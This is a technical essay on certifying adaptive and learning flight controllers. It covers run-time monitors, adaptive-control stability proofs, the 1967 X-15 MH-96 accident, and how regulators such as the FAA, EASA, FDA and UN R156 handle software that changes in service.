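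The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory open to remote users, works this way. Users upload programs to control a group of small wheeled robots. The laboratory doesn't verify the programs, but a barrier function prevents the robots from colliding. This is a favourable case, because cameras track every robot and a simple model describes how the robots move. In an aircraft, each of the first three premises can fail.

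### Where the premises fail

The first premise holds only if the system can reach a safe state. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aeroplane can circle, but only until its fuel runs out. If the inner controller is landing an airliner in fog with little fuel left, the backup controller must be able to land it too, and verifying that it can may be as hard as verifying the inner controller. Two safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues note that if avoiding the ground would take an aircraft into a closed area, one existing design deals with the more critical danger first and may break the other limit.

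The second premise fails if sensors give the monitor wrong readings. Suppose the floor is at 500 metres and the altimeter reads 100 metres too high. At a true altitude of 550 metres, the barrier function permits a descent of 15 metres per second instead of 5, and would let the aircraft sink towards 400 metres. If engineers know that the altimeter is never wrong by more than 30 metres, they can compensate by raising the floor by 30 metres, but no margin covers an unlimited error. A navigation failure could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and disables itself if they fail, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

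Monitoring is harder when the controller relies on cameras. If the controller's network fails to detect an obstacle, a monitor that relies on the same network will miss it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, and suggests using different sensors and algorithms to reduce shared failures. But if only a trained network can detect the obstacle, the monitor contains a learned component, which engineers have to assure by other means.

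The first and third premises rely on a model of the aircraft. If ice halves the acceleration that the backup controller can produce, an aircraft descending at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to level off instead of 60. A monitor that waits until the aircraft is 60 metres above the floor then lets it sink 40 metres below the floor. Engineers can design for the worst ice they expect, but the monitor will then intervene earlier than necessary on flights with less ice. The inner controller can also bring the aircraft into conditions that the model doesn't cover, such as the low speeds in the VISTA tests. A network trained to get as close to the limits as possible might bring the aircraft into such conditions more often than a cautious pilot would.

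### Needless interventions and the rate of rescues

Needless interventions are harmless in some machines. A lift door that reopens needlessly delays passengers by a few seconds, so designers can make its sensor very cautious. In an aircraft, a sudden manoeuvre can injure people or cause a collision, and needless activations of MCAS contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. Suppose a monitor intervenes needlessly once in 10,000 hours and one in 1,000 of those interventions ends in a crash. The monitor would then cause one crash in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate that airliner rules allow for a catastrophic failure condition.

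How often a monitor intervenes depends partly on the inner controller, because one that stays well inside the safe set rarely triggers it. The same applies to necessary interventions. If the inner controller needs rescuing $r$ times an hour, and the wrapper fails to rescue the aircraft with probability $q$ each time, the rate of accidents is

$$r \times q$$

If the wrapper fails once in 10,000 rescues, the inner controller must need rescuing no more than once in 100,000 hours to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a rescue would demonstrate that. Run-time assurance can therefore make an otherwise impossible test of the inner controller feasible, but the test is still necessary. Hobbs and colleagues agree that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the inner controller.

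The wrapper also needs more than testing. The 1,670 Auto GCAS recoveries without a failure support a claim that at most about one in 560 would fail, so most of the confidence in a figure like one in 10,000 would have to come from proof and careful development. The multiplication also assumes that rescues are no more likely to fail in the conditions that make them necessary, but ice, for example, might both confuse the inner controller and weaken the backup manoeuvre.

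Engineers can also look for early signs of trouble in the inner controller. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) combines run-time limits with "watchdog" software that monitors a network's internal activity to predict when its performance will decline. The paper applies this framework to a network trained by reinforcement learning to control a spacecraft's orientation, from simulation to testing in orbit. That network is frozen, so how often it needs intervention changes only if conditions do. A controller that learns in service may later need intervention more often than it did in testing, and if the barrier function learns too, the wrapper is no longer the one that engineers verified.

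## Adaptive flight controllers and their record

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters in flight by a stated rule, so engineers can try to prove that the aircraft stays stable as the controller changes. With such a proof, the safety case would depend less on an outside monitor. Adaptive controllers have flown on test aircraft since the late 1950s, and one contributed to a fatal accident in 1967.

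### A controller that sets its own gain

Let $x$ be an aircraft's deviation from the intended pitch angle, in degrees, and $u$ the controller's correction. A very simple model of the aircraft is

$$\dot x = ax + u$$

The dot means the rate of change per second. With no control input, a deviation grows if $a$ is positive and fades if $a$ is negative. Ordinary feedback sets $u = -kx$, so the deviation changes at the rate $(a-k)x$ and dies out if the gain $k$ is larger than $a$.

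Now suppose that damage has changed $a$ and nobody knows the new value. An adaptive controller can keep raising its gain for as long as any deviation remains:

$$\dot k = \gamma x^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, take the Lyapunov function

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2\gamma}$$

and calculate how fast it changes:

$$\dot V = x\dot x + \frac{(k-a-1)\,\dot k}{\gamma} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-1)x^2 = -x^2$$

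$V$ never rises, so neither the deviation nor the gain can grow without limit. $V$ also cannot fall below zero, so the total of $x^2$ over all future time is at most the starting value of $V$. Since $x$ cannot jump, it must shrink to zero. The unknown $a$ cancels out of the calculation, and the controller does not need to estimate it.

Even with this proof, the deviation can grow before it shrinks. With $a = 2$, a starting deviation of 1 degree, a starting gain of zero and $\gamma = 1$, the deviation reaches 2.24 degrees before the gain is high enough to reduce it, and the gain ends at 4.24. With $\gamma = 200$, the deviation peaks at only 1.01 degrees, but the gain ends at 16.3. (Both results follow because $\gamma x^2 + (k-a)^2$ stays constant.) Faster adaptation therefore reduces the peak deviation but leaves a higher gain, and high gains are dangerous in real aircraft.

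### Parameter drift

The adaptation rule can only raise the gain, because $x^2$ is never negative. A real sensor adds noise to $x$, so the gain keeps climbing even when the aircraft is steady. If $\gamma = 1$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, its average square is 0.01, and the gain rises by about 0.01 per second.

Real commands are also delayed. With $a = 0$ and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable when the gain times the delay exceeds π/2, as with the altitude-hold autopilot, so the limit is a gain of about 15.7. Starting from zero, noise alone raises the gain to that limit in about 1,570 seconds, or 26 minutes. The aircraft then begins to oscillate, which increases $x^2$ and makes the gain rise even faster.

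The proof is correct, but it assumes perfect measurements and an immediate response. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed in simulations that the adaptive controllers of the time could become unstable in a similar way when small disturbances combined with fast motions missing from the aircraft model.

Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. One is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the measured deviation is small. If the dead zone is three standard deviations wide, occasional larger noise readings still trigger adaptation, but the gain takes about 15 hours to reach the limit instead of 26 minutes. However, the controller also stops adapting to real deviations smaller than 0.3 degrees.

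Leakage makes the gain decay steadily:

$$\dot k = \gamma x^2 - \rho k$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ per second, the noise holds the gain at about 1 and the drift stops. But an aircraft with $a = 2$ needs a gain above 2. After the controller has stabilised the aircraft with a gain of 4.24, leakage would bring the gain below 2 in about two minutes of calm flight, and the deviation would start to grow again.

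Gain limits stop the drift. If engineers know that $a$ is never above 4, they can cap the gain at 5 or a little more, and the proof still holds because $a + 1$ is within the permitted range. Projection does the same for a controller with many parameters by removing the part of any update that would take the parameters outside a permitted region. Engineers have to choose that region in advance, so if the aircraft is damaged more than they expected, the controller may be unable to adapt far enough.

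### L1 adaptive control

Adaptation has to be fast enough to deal with a failure, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that in many designs a fast setting leads to poor stability and violent transients. L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan developed in the 2000s, separates the two. A simple example is

$$\dot x = -x + u + d$$

where $d$ stands for everything that the aircraft model leaves out. The controller runs its own prediction of $x$, compares it with the measured value many times a second, and uses the difference to update an estimate $\hat d$. It then passes the estimate through a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones, before using it to move the control surfaces:

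$$\dot u = -\omega\,(u + \hat d)$$

With $\omega = 5$ per second, the controller cancels 95 percent of a steady disturbance in about 0.6 seconds, but the filter passes only a tenth of any 8 Hz oscillation in the estimate to the controls. Engineers can make the estimate as fast as the computer allows without speeding up the filter.

The example also shows what critics dislike about L1. If the estimate were instantaneous, $\hat d$ would equal $\dot x + x - u$, and substituting this into the filter gives

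$$\dot u = -\omega(\dot x + x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = -\omega x - \omega\!\int\! x\,dt$$

This conventional controller has fixed gains, so nothing in it drifts, and it tolerates a delay of about 0.31 seconds. In 2014 Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and others raised the general objection that L1 adaptive control approaches a fixed linear controller as its adaptation gets faster. That is partly an advantage for certification, since engineers know how to check a fixed linear controller, but it also raises the question of whether a conventional design would have done as well.

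### The MH-96 on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and dropped. Three X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. On a high flight, the aircraft left the dense air in which its tail surfaces worked, coasted through a near-vacuum where the pilot steered with small jets, and re-entered the atmosphere minutes later, so no single control gain suited the whole flight.

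Only the third X-15, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's measured rate of rotation with the rate that a simple model predicted from the pilot's stick movements, and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to quiver, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and lowered it when the quivering passed a threshold. It needed no measurements of airspeed or air density. The MH-96 predated most work on stability proofs for adaptive controllers.

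NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) judged the MH-96 adaptive controller better for flights out of the atmosphere than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. The MH-96 damped oscillations early in re-entry, before the air loads built up. The aircraft also still handled well when engineers changed its shape, for example by coating one tail surface with half an inch of experimental material.

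But the gain was away from its ideal value most of the time. Electrical noise, turbulence and busy stick movements lowered it, because the gain changer could not distinguish them from the quivering. Slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small oscillations, so the gain drifted too high. Pilots usually didn't notice either effect.

Large commands were more dangerous. The control surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, so they lagged when the MH-96 commanded faster movement. Large commands also masked the quivering, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. Pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces, so a large pitch command could leave no movement for roll. On two flights the aircraft became briefly uncontrollable in roll.

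### The accident of 15 November 1967

Air Force Major Michael Adams piloted the X-15-3 on its 65th flight, with a planned altitude of about 250,000 feet and several experiments on board. One was a probe in the right wingtip pod, driven by an off-the-shelf electric motor that had caused no trouble on flights at lower altitudes. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the sequence of events to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

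| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet the probe's motor begins to arc, which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 1:27 | He switches the attitude display to a rarely used precision mode |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the nose starts to drift right |
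| 2:21 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2:58 | Just past the peak, he switches to manual control of the jets but leaves the MH-96 on |
| 3:32 | He says that the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 starts to swing the control surfaces from limit to limit at full speed |
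| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The MH-96 turned on the jets based on its own gain, so noise that lowered the gain could also turn them off. This probably explains why Adams had only intermittent control near the top of the climb, where the tail surfaces were useless.

The display then misled Adams. In normal mode, a needle on the attitude indicator helped the pilot keep the nose pointing along the flight path. In precision mode the same needle showed bank, and nothing on the instrument showed which mode was on. Adams moved the manual stick as if the needle were in normal mode, so he was probably mistaking bank for an error in the nose's direction and trying to correct it while the nose swung further round.

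Ground controllers told the pilot that his heading was "real good", and 24 seconds later that he was in "real good shape". All the data from the aircraft had turned erratic a minute after launch, which could have warned them of electrical trouble, but they couldn't see which way the nose was pointing. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board later recommended a heading display for the control room and vertigo screening for pilots.

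The X-15-3 entered the spin at about 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, and recovered at about 118,000 feet. The air was thickening quickly, and NASA's 1971 report found that the MH-96 then saturated, as it had on earlier flights. The oscillation left Adams without the control he needed to pull out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, killing him.

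### Controller, displays and people

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Later analyses differ on how much the controller was to blame.

Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the managers who let untested experimental equipment on board. They think the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the danger. In their view, he could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think he forgot to turn off the MH-96 when he took manual control, and that turning it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But they note that his workload was extremely high, and they found no evidence that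 disorientation affected him during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres.

In *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi put more weight on how electrical, control and instrument failures combined, and on oversights in the cockpit's design. Dana, who flew the X-15, wrote in *The X-15 Airplane* (1992) that the electrical problem distracted Adams and may have led him to misread his displays.

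In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the MH-96 controller and represented the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, spun and crashed. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. It calculates how much of the error comes from saturated control surfaces and adapts only to the rest, which addresses the flaw that caused the MH-96 to adapt wrongly. With the new controller, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the flight under the same conditions.

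Dydek and colleagues conclude that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe, which goes well beyond their evidence. They assumed the 80 percent loss, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin, nor did it include a pilot misreading a needle. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) present the work more cautiously, as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

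The MH-96 did not start the chain of events, and the display probably contributed more to the spin than the controller did. But after Adams came out of the spin, the controller caused an oscillation that prevented his recovery and led to the loss of the aircraft. The controller's 64 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence of safety, since they support only the claim that the loss rate was no higher than about one in 21 flights. Analysis would have been more useful than further flights. NASA later reported that the oscillation can be explained by describing-function analysis, a prediction method engineers already had in the 1960s. Jeb Orr, who led the technical work of the 2014 review, thought that engineers relying on simulation alone might have missed it.

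### Neural networks and L1 in flight

In the 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned in flight and added corrections to a conventional controller's commands. Engineers froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces to imitate damage, and pilots flew in formation with another aircraft with the learning on and off. The networks generally improved the pitch response but also introduced a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and add to the motion.

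NASA later tested three much simpler adaptive controllers on an F-18. The simplest adjusted one parameter for pitch and one for roll, and the most complex adjusted two for each. When engineers simulated a fault that made roll commands also pitch the aircraft, the most complex version raised the pilots' ratings from the middle of three levels to the best. The aircraft generally handled better with the more complex controllers, but they would take more work to verify.

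L1 controllers flew on a small unmanned model of an airliner at NASA in 2010 and on a piloted Learjet in 2015. When the Learjet's test system imitated faulty aircraft, the L1 controller generally brought the handling back close to the intended behaviour. These were short research flights, and on the Learjet a safety pilot and a conventional system were ready to take over.

Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing uses adaptive control in a production guided bomb and that Rockwell Collins demonstrated it on a small unmanned F-18. In 2016 they knew of no adaptive controller in any commercial aircraft.

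### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, has an adaptive controller that borrows ideas from the X-15 but has far less authority. A conventional fixed-gain controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies its commands by a factor $g$. In simplified form,

$$\dot g = \alpha e^2 - \beta g s - \rho\,(g-1)$$

The error $e$ is the difference between the rocket's response and that of a reference model, and $s$ measures unwanted oscillation in the commands. A large error raises $g$ and oscillation lowers it. The last term is leakage that pulls $g$ towards 1 instead of zero, so on a normal flight the rocket returns to its conventional controller. The published design also keeps $g$ between about 0.5 and 2.

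Engineers normally design the fixed controller to remain stable if its gain halves or doubles, so the adaptive part cannot make a normal rocket unstable just by settling at a bad value. A damaged rocket may lack that margin, and then the adaptation may help or may be too limited to.

NASA tested the software in 2013 on an F-18, which it programmed to rotate as slowly as the much larger rocket. The aircraft flew more than 100 simulated launch trajectories, including extreme ones. To justify the controller, NASA cited a review of launch-vehicle data from 1990 to 2002, which found that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated more than 40 percent of the failures that began with some other malfunction. That category includes much more than adaptive control, so the figure does not show how many launches this controller would have saved. Orr's work also connects the two programmes,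 since ACGSC's *X 15 lecture agenda* lists him as a flight control specialist for the SLS.

The SLS has flown twice. Artemis I launched in November 2022 with no crew, and Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Both ascents went well, so the adaptive controller probably had little to correct, and the flights are weak evidence of how it would handle an emergency. The SLS is also an easier case than an airliner because slow drift has little time to build up. Its main engines burn for about eight minutes, whereas an airliner may fly for 15 hours.

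### DO-178C and an adaptive controller

Wilkinson and colleagues worked through DO-178C's objectives for an example adaptive flight controller to find out what certification would involve. The controller would learn in the background but use its new parameters only when the pilot or a health-monitoring system triggered the change, for instance after a failure. They found many of the objectives harder to meet than for a fixed controller.

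| What DO-178C requires | Difficulty for the example controller |
|---|---|
| System requirements refined step by step into code | Stability and convergence may be lost along the way |
| Two-way traceability | Links cannot easily show that the requirements cover everything the controller may learn, or rule out unintended behaviour |
| Enough memory and computing time | The worst case may depend on what the controller has learned |
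| Tests with normal and abnormal inputs | Engineers must cover the learned states too, often without knowing the right output |
| Structural coverage | It measures which code the tests exercised, but not which learned states |
| Qualified software tools | A tool would have to generate adaptive code reliably, or simulate behaviour that keeps changing |

Other objectives, such as following coding standards and keeping programs from interfering with each other, seemed no harder. The researchers ran out of resources before they could settle every case.

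They mainly proposed dealing with adaptation at system level, before anyone writes the software. Engineers would prove, for example with a Lyapunov function, that the adaptation is stable and settles quickly enough, and would state the proof's assumptions. In flight, monitors would check those assumptions, the parameter limits and the use of computing resources, and would start a recovery if any check failed.

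Three further requirements are that the controller should take control only when appropriate, should not jolt the aircraft when it switches on or off, and should not adapt to noise. A fader can smooth the switch by blending the conventional and adaptive commands. For noise, the researchers suggest a dead zone, or learning only when the aircraft is moving enough for the measurements to be informative. The MH-96 would have failed at least two of these requirements, because noise altered its gain and it stayed on after Adams had taken manual control.

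Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that this approach needs no major change to the regulations. That is optimistic, because the approach depends on two techniques that they said did not yet exist. The first would divide the possible states of the learned parameters into a manageable number of groups, so that checking one state in each group would be enough. The second would measure how much of the range of states engineers had checked, as structural coverage measures how much of the code tests have exercised.

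## Approving controllers that change in service

A regulator can approve each new version of a changing controller, a range of changes planned in advance, or the process that makes the changes. Suppose a manufacturer wants to raise an autopilot's altitude-hold gain from 0.10 to 0.12 per second. If the regulator approves each version, the manufacturer submits the new gain with new evidence. If the regulator has already approved a range of 0.05 to 0.4 and the tests that any new gain must pass, the manufacturer runs those tests and makes the change. If the regulator has approved the process, it has examined the people or the rule that chooses the gain and may never see the new value.

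Approving the process for changing a controller allows the fastest changes, but the regulator has to judge changes that nobody has made yet. In aviation, EASA already does this on a small scale. A company it has approved as a design organisation can classify its own design changes and approve the minor ones. A retrained flight-control network would be hard to classify as minor, because retraining can alter any part of its behaviour.

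### The FAA and EASA on learning in service

The FAA expects developers to assure each new version of a learned network. It considers frequent updates an opportunity as well as a challenge, because data from service can quickly reveal faults and show how urgently they need fixing.

The FAA worries that a controller that keeps learning in flight could learn something inaccurate, or something that doesn't generalise, and gradually become less safe. In 2024 it gave the problem low priority and expected research on it to stay at the earliest stage for more than three years. By contrast, the agency thought agreed methods for highly critical fixed networks might be possible in three to five years.

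The FAA has suggested recurrent certification, which might resemble the regular checks that airline pilots take. That would suit a controller that changes slowly. But in the earlier example of an adaptive controller with a noisy sensor, the gain drifted from zero to the edge of instability in 26 minutes, so even a daily check would have missed it. Controllers that learn quickly need the FAA's other suggestion, active monitoring of performance.

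EASA's first binding rules will apparently leave out learning in service. The November 2025 proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone operators. EASA (2026) did not mention learning in operation when it announced its latest draft guidance. The draft covers reinforcement learning, but such training can take place entirely in a simulator, so this does not mean that EASA would accept a controller that learns in flight.

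*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) says practical guidance for the period after approval is vague or depends on developers and operators. It proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to existing certification processes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends stating which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on. For instance, if winter flights differ from the data used to set a monitor's alarm threshold, engineers must recalibrate the threshold, but a proof about the backup controller may still hold.

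### Predetermined change control plans

Medical regulators have gone further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can later make them without applying again.

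Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section also lets the FDA require suitable labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance, which is not binding, sets out the three parts the FDA expects in a plan. The example in the table is an invented plan for a network that predicts blood glucose for an insulin pump.

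| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer supplies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and whether they will be automatic and the same on every device | Retrain the network up to twice a year on data from more patients, with the same inputs and outputs, and send the same version to everyone |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with pass marks fixed in advance | Test on 2,000 new patients; the average error must fall, and the network must miss no more than 2 percent of dangerous lows in any age group |
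| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Predictions may improve overall but get worse for children, so the protocol tests children separately |

If a retrained network misses more than 2 percent of dangerous lows in children, the manufacturer cannot release it under this plan, even if it is better on average. A change outside the plan, such as connecting a new kind of glucose sensor, may need a new application. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a modest number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

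Repeated updates also make the pass marks less reliable. If a bad version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tries 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. The protocol therefore needs fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts.

The FDA authorised devices with such plans before the 2022 law, including Caption Guidance in February 2020. The software shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe over the heart and checks whether the image is good enough. In a study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and experts found 98.8 percent of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA later highlighted the company's use of a change control plan for future modifications. The risk was moderate, because a person moves the probe and a cardiologist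 can reject a poor image.

The guidance allows for changes to take effect without a person releasing them. Under it, manufacturers should state whether software will make a change automatically, and whether devices may adapt to individual hospitals or patients. No authorised device appears to have used a plan to retrain and update itself in this way yet, although the FDA's public summaries are often too brief to confirm this.

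In May 2023, the FDA cleared an adaptive controller, the iLet insulin pump from Beta Bionics. The pump starts with only the user's body weight and then continually adjusts its dosing to that person, without anyone releasing an update. Adaptation is part of the original design, so the FDA in effect approved the adaptation process. In a 13-week trial, 219 people used the pump and 107 continued their usual treatment. Average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the pump and stayed at 7.7 percent without it.

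The trial tested the adaptation itself, because the pump adapted to each of the 219 users separately. It was too small to show whether the pump increases the risk of rare harms. Severe low blood sugar occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the pump and 10.8 times without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors in insulin dosing are also easier to correct than errors in flying, because blood sugar usually changes over many minutes and the user can respond to an alarm by eating sugar.

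### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to road vehicles in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not the United States. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record the software on each vehicle type, protect updates from tampering, and determine whether each update affects a system that needs official approval, such as braking or steering. If an update changes an approved system in a relevant way, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

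The regulation also requires the vehicle to have enough power to complete an update and, if the update fails, to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the driver what the update changes.

A change control plan sets criteria the updated device must meet, but Regulation No. 156 mainly covers how the manufacturer handles updates. It leaves to other regulations any test of whether a retrained steering network steers better than the old one. It also relies on the manufacturer to recognise which functions an update affects, which can be difficult with learned software, as Waymo's 2025 recall shows. The release that caused its cars to pass stopped school buses had changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, but not the feature for stopping behind the buses.

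### Regression tests, shadow running and staged release

Developers can catch some of these effects with regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version. An average score is not enough, because it can improve even when the new version makes new errors. If a network's errors fall from 1,000 to 800 per million test images, retraining may have fixed 600 errors and introduced 400. In 2021 Yan and colleagues at Amazon called such new errors negative flips and proposed a training method that reduces them. For a safety-critical function, engineers can require that the new version pass every case in a list of dangerous situations, whatever its average score.

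In shadow running, the new version receives live sensor data and computes commands, but the old version keeps control. This tests the new version in real conditions without letting it cause harm, but it can miss instability. Suppose that, in the altitude-hold model with a two-second delay, the old version uses a gain of 0.1 per second, which is stable, and the new version uses 0.9, which is unstable. While the old version holds the aircraft within 2 feet of its target, the two versions' commands differ by at most 1.6 feet per second, which looks harmless. The new version's corrections make the error grow only when it takes control.

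Staged release limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. Suppose a new version causes one accident in 10,000 flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 115 accidents in two weeks. If the manufacturer first updates only 100 aircraft, it should expect about one in that time. But two weeks without an accident on those 100 aircraft would show only that the accident rate is probably below about one in 3,800 hours. Staged release can reveal a very bad update but cannot show that an update meets airliner standards.

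On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world all at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

An automatic return to the previous version must work even if the new software fails completely. A separate, simpler program can keep a copy of the old version and restore it when the new one stops responding or breaks a limit. In flight, it must do this without jolting the aircraft. For a learning controller, the previous version may be the wrong one to restore. If the controller has raised its gain because ice has made the elevator less effective, restoring the old gain removes a correction the aircraft needs.

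### Learning inside a safe set

Instead of checking changes one at a time, engineers can let a controller learn freely within limits that should keep it safe. A barrier function provides such limits, but it relies on a model of the machine, and wind or a new load can make that model wrong. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, let a small neural network learn the model's errors in flight. They write the machine's motion as

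$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u + d(x)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command, $f$ and $g$ the known model, and $d$ the unknown disturbance. The network supplies an estimate $\hat d$, and a separate calculation supplies an error bound $D$. The controller then picks the permitted command closest to the one requested, assuming the worst disturbance within $D$ of the estimate. If the network estimates that wind is pushing a drone towards an obstacle at 2 metres per second squared, with an error of up to 1, the controller allows for 3. Once more data has reduced the error bound to 0.2, it allows for 2.2 and can let the drone fly closer.

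The bound $D$ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the network's recent errors to predict the size of the next one. For a 90 percent confidence level, the method sets $D$ so that about 90 percent of recent errors fall below it, giving the newest errors the most weight. Each second in the simulations, the computer chose a command 100 times, updated $D$ ten times and updated the network twice.

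Nobody can measure the disturbance directly, so Pan and colleagues offer two ways to find the network's errors. The approximate method calculates the disturbance from successive measurements of the machine's state, and depends on how accurate they are. The rigorous method uses a theorem. If forecasts of the machine's state are wrong by at most $q$ with probability $1-\alpha/2$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

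$$\|\hat d - d\| \le (2 + L_h)\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(l_h L_h + l_t L_t)$$

$L_t$ and $L_h$ limit how sharply the true and estimated disturbances can vary between states, and $l_t$ and $l_h$ limit how fast the real and predicted states can change. Engineers must assume a value for $L_t$ because the disturbance is unknown. If the wind changes more sharply than they assumed, as it might at the edge of a building, the theorem no longer applies.

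Pan and colleagues first simulated a robot that tried to follow a path inside an obstacle, so only the barrier kept it out. They set a confidence level of 60 percent, because a higher one made the controller too cautious at the start. Both the approximate and the rigorous method kept the robot at a safe distance in every test. When the disturbance kept changing, the robot stayed an average of 0.36 metres from the obstacle with the approximate method, 1.59 metres with a barrier that assumed the worst and did not learn, and 2.62 metres with the rigorous method. In that case, the rigorous method's stronger guarantee made it more cautious than the barrier that did not learn.

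They then flew a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second from three fans. The drone had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. These flights used the approximate method with a 90 percent confidence level. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Controller | Time spent too close | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier without learning, worst case assumed | 0.06 percent | 0.27 m |
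| Earlier adaptive barriers (two versions) | 53 percent | 0.06 m |
| Network that starts training after about 4 seconds of data | 1.43 percent | 0.18 m |
| Network that starts training after 20 seconds of data | 0.38 percent | 0.16 m |
| Network trained before flight (two versions) | 0.41 and 1.38 percent | 0.14 and 0.12 m |

The network was far safer than the earlier adaptive barriers, but it broke the limit more often than the barrier without learning. The violations were mostly small, and on a typical flight even the network that started training earliest came at most about 12 centimetres too close. The flights used the approximate method, so they did not test the theorem.

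The 90 percent also applies to each moment, so it is not the probability of a safe flight. If errors were independent from one command to the next, the chance that all 100 errors in a single second stayed within $D$ would be about 0.003 percent. Real errors come in runs, though, and an error larger than $D$ does not necessarily bring the drone too close. Conformal prediction also assumes that future errors resemble recent ones. The weighted method rests on a 2023 theorem by Barber and colleagues that subtracts a penalty for changing conditions, but Pan and colleagues leave this penalty out of their bound.

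### Changes that come with a proof

Engineers could require a safety proof for each change a controller makes to its own code. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the basic technique, proof-carrying code, in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

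Let $S(c)$ mean that program $c$ keeps the aircraft within its limits under stated assumptions. Engineers prove $S(c_0)$ for the first program, $c_0$. A small, fixed checker then lets program $c_n$ replace itself with $c_{n+1}$ only if the new program comes with a valid proof of $S(c_{n+1})$. Every version is therefore safe if the assumptions hold, even if the controller generates its changes at random. Engineers have to assure only the first program, the checker, the safety rule and the mechanism that installs new code.

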